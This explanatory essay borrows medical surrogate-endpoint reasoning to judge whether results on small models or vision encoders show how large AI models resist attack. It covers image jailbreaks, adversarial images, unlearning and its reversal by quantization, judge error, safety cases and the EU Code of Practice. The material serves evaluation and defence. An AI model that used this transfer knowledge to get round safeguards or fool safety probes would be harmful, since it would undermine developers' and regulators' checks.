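Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A trial may take many years to show whether a drug saves lives, so they often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. In one type of early breast cancer, it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*).

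In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when such a substitution is valid. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate endpoint and $T$ for the outcome that matters. The main condition is

$$\Pr(T\mid S,Z)=\Pr(T\mid S)$$

Prentice's first condition is that once we know the surrogate $S$, knowing which treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome $T$. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that he stated this for rates of an event over time. He also required that $S$ predict $T$ and that a treatment's effect on $S$ change the average risk of $T$. The first condition holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and no hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

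A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart fails the test, because among patients whose tumours shrank equally, those who took the drug would be more likely to die. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives the example of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial but was later taken off the European Union market.

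Few surrogates fully meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The usual statistical check, as described in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, is that the treatment's effect on the outcome should become statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate. This check can mislead because a small sample alone can make the effect insignificant.

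The criterion is still useful for AI because applying it requires working out how a defence affects the outcome. Let $Z$ be the choice of defence, $S$ its score on the surrogate, and $T$ the target's behaviour under attack.

If the surrogate is an encoder inside the target, the criterion can come close to holding. By the composition argument, a complete record of the encoder's output would capture every effect that hardening the encoder has on the target's answers. But researchers use a score, such as accuracy under one attack, and two encoders with equal scores can pass on different errors. For example, TeCoA-2 beat FARE-2 as a classifier but did worse inside LLaVA. The criterion also fails if the input reaches the target by another route, as prompts do through FLUX's T5 encoder.

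A separate encoder fails the criterion. An altered image changes ChatGPT's answer through ChatGPT's own vision components, regardless of what it does to CLIP. The image affects both models, but its effect on one does not cause its effect on the other.

The same is true of a smaller or older model. A developer applies an unlearning method to the small model and separately to the large one. TEA and DES, for example, had almost equal robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.4 ($S$) but very different robustness on version 3.5 ($T$). The choice of method must therefore affect the newer generator in some way that does not show up in the older one. For separate encoders and smaller models, we can ask at most that surrogate results reliably predict target results.

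### Why correlation is not enough

A high correlation between surrogate and target scores can look like the prediction one wants. Here is an example with invented rates of harmful answers, in per cent:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 10 |
| Company B | 10 | 20 |
| Company C | 20 | 40 |
| Company C with defence 1 | 15 | 32 |
| Company C with defence 2 | 10 | 38 |
| Company C with defence 3 | 5 | 32 |

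At every company, the large model's rate is exactly twice the small model's. By that rule, company C's large model should have a rate of 10 per cent with defence 3, but the actual rate is 32 per cent. The three defences improve the small model by 5, 10 and 15 points and the large one by 8, 2 and 8, and these improvements have zero correlation. The companies' scores may correlate only because a careful company takes care with all its models.

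Buyse and colleagues draw this distinction between patients and treatments. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the risk of a later relapse or similar event. But a treatment's effect on how many tumours disappeared explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on that risk. In the other type of breast cancer trial mentioned above, the effect on relapse or death explained 85 per cent of the variation in the effect on survival. A surrogate can therefore be good for comparing treatments, but researchers have to establish this by measuring both endpoints for many treatments.

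The relationship can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on tumour progression explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival when patients had few further treatments available. In a later analysis, after more treatments had become available, it explained 46 per cent. AI companies likewise add filters and retrain their models, so a relationship measured on last year's systems may not hold for current ones.

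Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement on the surrogate that justifies predicting any improvement in the outcome. Suppose past defences improved the target by 0.8 times as much as the surrogate, give or take 12 points. The threshold would be 15 points, because 0.8 × 15 equals the 12-point margin. A defence that improved the surrogate by 10 points might not improve the target at all.

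One failed transfer does not prove that a surrogate is useless. In the cancer-screening simulations of *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, trials had a 76 per cent chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but a 37 per cent chance of detecting one on deaths, so many would detect only the effect on the surrogate even though both were real. The same can happen when researchers test a defence on thousands of prompts to an open model but only a few dozen to an expensive commercial one.

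### Reading a reported transfer rate

A transfer rate describes only the models tested, and researchers may choose those models for reasons that affect the result. One study of altered portraits, for example, left out models that decline to identify people. An average can also hide large differences between models. O-Attack succeeded on 62 to 86 per cent of images, depending on the commercial model.

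Unpublished failures are harder to allow for. Suppose 20 teams each test a method that does not transfer, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. The chance that at least one team gets a false success it could publish is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Large studies of failure, such as the one on image jailbreaks by Schaeffer and colleagues, are valuable partly because they report results that a collection of successes would leave out.

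The judge's errors can distort a rate in either direction. If a judge flags a share $q$ of all outputs, including a share $a$ of the real successes and a share $b$ of the failures, the true success rate is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

If a judge catches 90 per cent of successes ($a$) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of failures ($b$), a reported success rate of 12 per cent corresponds to a true rate of (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 2.5 per cent. NudeNet produced such false positives when it flagged clothed people in FLUX's pictures. People have to estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking a sample of the outputs, preferably from the same target, because a judge may make more mistakes on one generator than on another.

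A reader also needs the rate without the attack, which was missing from the disputed report of image jailbreaks on LLaVA. For a defence, the useful comparison is the share of attacks that succeed without it.

A success rate of zero needs a margin of error too. If an attack fails in all $n$ independent attempts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its success rate is roughly $3/n$, or 2 per cent for 150 attempts. But if the 150 attempts reuse 25 images six times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the image, the limit is closer to 11 per cent. Both limits apply only to the attack tested.

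### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a result on a surrogate should change one's mind. Let $H$ be the claim that a defence meets a stated standard on the target, and $E$ a pass on the surrogate. Then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, a developer gives the defence a 30 per cent chance of working on the target. With ordinary attacks, 90 per cent of the defences that work on the target pass on the surrogate, but so do 50 per cent of those that don't. A pass therefore raises confidence to

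$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.5\times0.7}=0.44$$

The second row of the table assumes a harder test, with attacks designed to break this particular defence:

| Test on the surrogate | Pass rate if the defence works on the target | Pass rate if it does not | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Attacks designed against the defence | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

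Passing the harder test is much stronger evidence for a defence, because fewer bad defences pass it. The easy test is still useful for rejecting candidates, since failing it cuts confidence in a defence from 30 to 8 per cent.

Passing the easy test on a second surrogate would raise confidence from 44 to 58 per cent if the two results were independent given $H$. If the second surrogate passes every defence that the first one passes, confidence stays at 44 per cent. Several CLIP models trained in similar ways may be close to this second case.

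Selective reporting can remove nearly all the value of a pass. If researchers test a defence on five independent surrogates and report only that one passed, they will have a pass to report almost 100 per cent of the time for a good defence and 97 per cent of the time for a bad one. A reader who knew this should raise their confidence in the defence only from 30 to 31 per cent.

In practice, the hardest figure to obtain is how often bad defences pass on the surrogate. Measuring it requires a record of defences tested on both surrogate and target, including those that failed. The scaling-law study of safety probes comes closest to such a record, but it included no attempts to fool the probes.

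### The proposal for small public versions

Outsiders might get better surrogates if companies had to supply them. In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters and use the same training data, and it would be trained partly on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. Researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could then transfer them to the large model.

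This would remove some of the differences that make current surrogates misleading, such as another company's data and design. Image jailbreaks and soft prompts transferred better between closely related models than between unrelated ones, which also supports the idea. But a distilled analog might learn the large model's refusals without its resistance to attack, as Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 did.

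The proposal's claims go beyond its evidence. In the main steering experiments it cites, the source models were between 12 and 38 per cent of the target's size, while an analog would be at most 5 per cent. Vitenko's later transfer to a 235-billion-parameter model is within the proposed range, but it concerned excessive checking. All four of the proposal's authors work at the company Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, is the first author of the steering study it relies on most. Independent replication is more important as a result, though the connection does not make the study wrong.

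The proposal also misreports one of its main sources. It says that researchers used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 and recovered over 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance on three benchmarks: MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. The original paper contains no such result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models this recovered:

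$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{larger model with weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{larger model with correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

On language tasks, training with a supervisor at GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap to GPT-4. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced the larger model's own confident answers. The figure was usually about 10 per cent for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models. None of the three benchmarks is among the 22 language datasets. The supervisors were small models related to GPT-4, not GPT-2 itself.

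The 90 per cent figure might come from confusing two measures. If the small model scores 60, GPT-4 scores 90 and the student scores 84, the student has recovered 80 per cent of the gap but reached 93 per cent of GPT-4's score. Even then, the benchmarks would still be wrong. Burns and colleagues also call their methods proofs of concept and do not recommend deploying them. They tested supervision by a weak model, not the transfer of a safety tool.

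The cost estimate is doubtful too. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000, or 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If both models train on the same data and use all their parameters for every word, a model with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters would need about 0.5 to 5 per cent of the compute. Sharing the large model's data pipeline, as the proposal suggests, would not reduce that compute.

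Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave in ways an analog does not, and they suggest a voluntary first year to find out. Even if transfer is unreliable, analogs could be useful because they would give outsiders a closer surrogate than they have now. This supports publishing analogs as research tools, but it is a much weaker reason to accept tests on an analog in place of tests on the large model.

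### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that developers should spell out how their evidence supports their conclusions. They describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

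Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI cyber risk because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. Someone who reasons that an encoder resisted attack, so the chatbot is safe from altered images, leaves the same gap. A fuller argument would need at least these claims:

- The encoder withstood attacks designed to break it.
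- The chatbot contains that encoder.
- Later training did not undo the hardening.
- Images reach the language model by no other route.
- The judge recognised harmful answers correctly.

Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true if the doubts are independent, and could be as little as 75 per cent sure if they are not. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* for a fragment of a cyber-risk case with seven components, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They add that the required confidence might be lower if several independent arguments support the same claim.

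They also recommend that people outside the company look for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail. Surrogate experiments are a good source of these. For example, the finding that quantization can undo unlearning is a reason to doubt any argument that relies on tests run before the deployed model was quantized.

Some AI safety researchers criticize safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, as Feakins and colleagues report, argues that the format harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers have a related worry about "paper safety", in which documents merely confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case begins during design and continues throughout a system's life. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of how engineers design them, and not just because test flights succeed. Small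 models could contribute during design, when the large model does not yet exist and developers can still change how they will train it.

### What the EU Code accepts

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when evidence about one model can reduce the testing of another. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

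The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if it built the model itself or has full access, including the weights. The reference model must also have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

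- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The developer must justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

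A model with this status does not need independent outside evaluation for that risk, and its developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the status can also exempt a developer from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

These rules let results from one model support safety claims about an equally or less capable one, whereas researchers usually study a small model to learn about a more capable one. Results from an 8-billion-parameter analog could not support a safety claim about a frontier model under these rules. Small models can still help a developer identify risks and design tests, but Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results must be a suitable proxy for behaviour outside the test. They also require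 safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

The conditions have two weaknesses. First, a model that was already on sale in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment, unless there are other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the lightweight benchmarks might miss a difference in robustness, as ordinary tests did with the copy of Llama 2. The third condition would catch that difference only if the developer knew that the copy's training made it more vulnerable.

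### Five tests, in order of cost

A developer or regulator could apply the following tests to a surrogate result, ordered roughly from least to most effort, and stop if the result fails one. An attack that has already succeeded on the target needs only the baseline and judging checks in the first test.

1. Other researchers can reproduce the result on the surrogate, with an untreated baseline and a judge whose errors they have measured. If the effect isn't real there, it gives no reason to expect one on the target. A strict version of this test could discard useful attacks, however, because the version of M-Attack that did best on its surrogates did worst on commercial models.

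2. Someone can name the route by which the result should carry over, such as a shared encoder or a fitted trend, and check that it is intact. This tells a developer which changes would break the transfer. The obvious objection is that the Apollo image fooled ChatGPT although outsiders do not know the route. An unexplained success still counts for the system on which it happened, but gives little basis for predicting the next one.

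3. The surrogate predicts results on models that played no part in developing the method, and does so better than a simple guess such as copying the surrogate's score. Researchers should record the forecast before they measure the outcome. Even a good record can fail when a company changes its post-training, as happened with sycophancy between two generations of Gemini.

4. A defence survives attacks designed to break it, on the most complete system available. FARE's apparent immunity to images made against the original CLIP shows why the attacks must target the defence itself. This test has no natural end, since a stronger attack may always appear, so a pass means little unless the testers state how much computing power and access the attackers had.

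5. The result holds on the target, in the version people use, after all later training and quantization and with its filters in place. One could object that a developer who can run this test has no need of a surrogate. But a surrogate can reduce fifty candidate defences to two or three worth testing at full size. For a defence in a closed model, the developer has to run this test or give independent evaluators enough access to do it.
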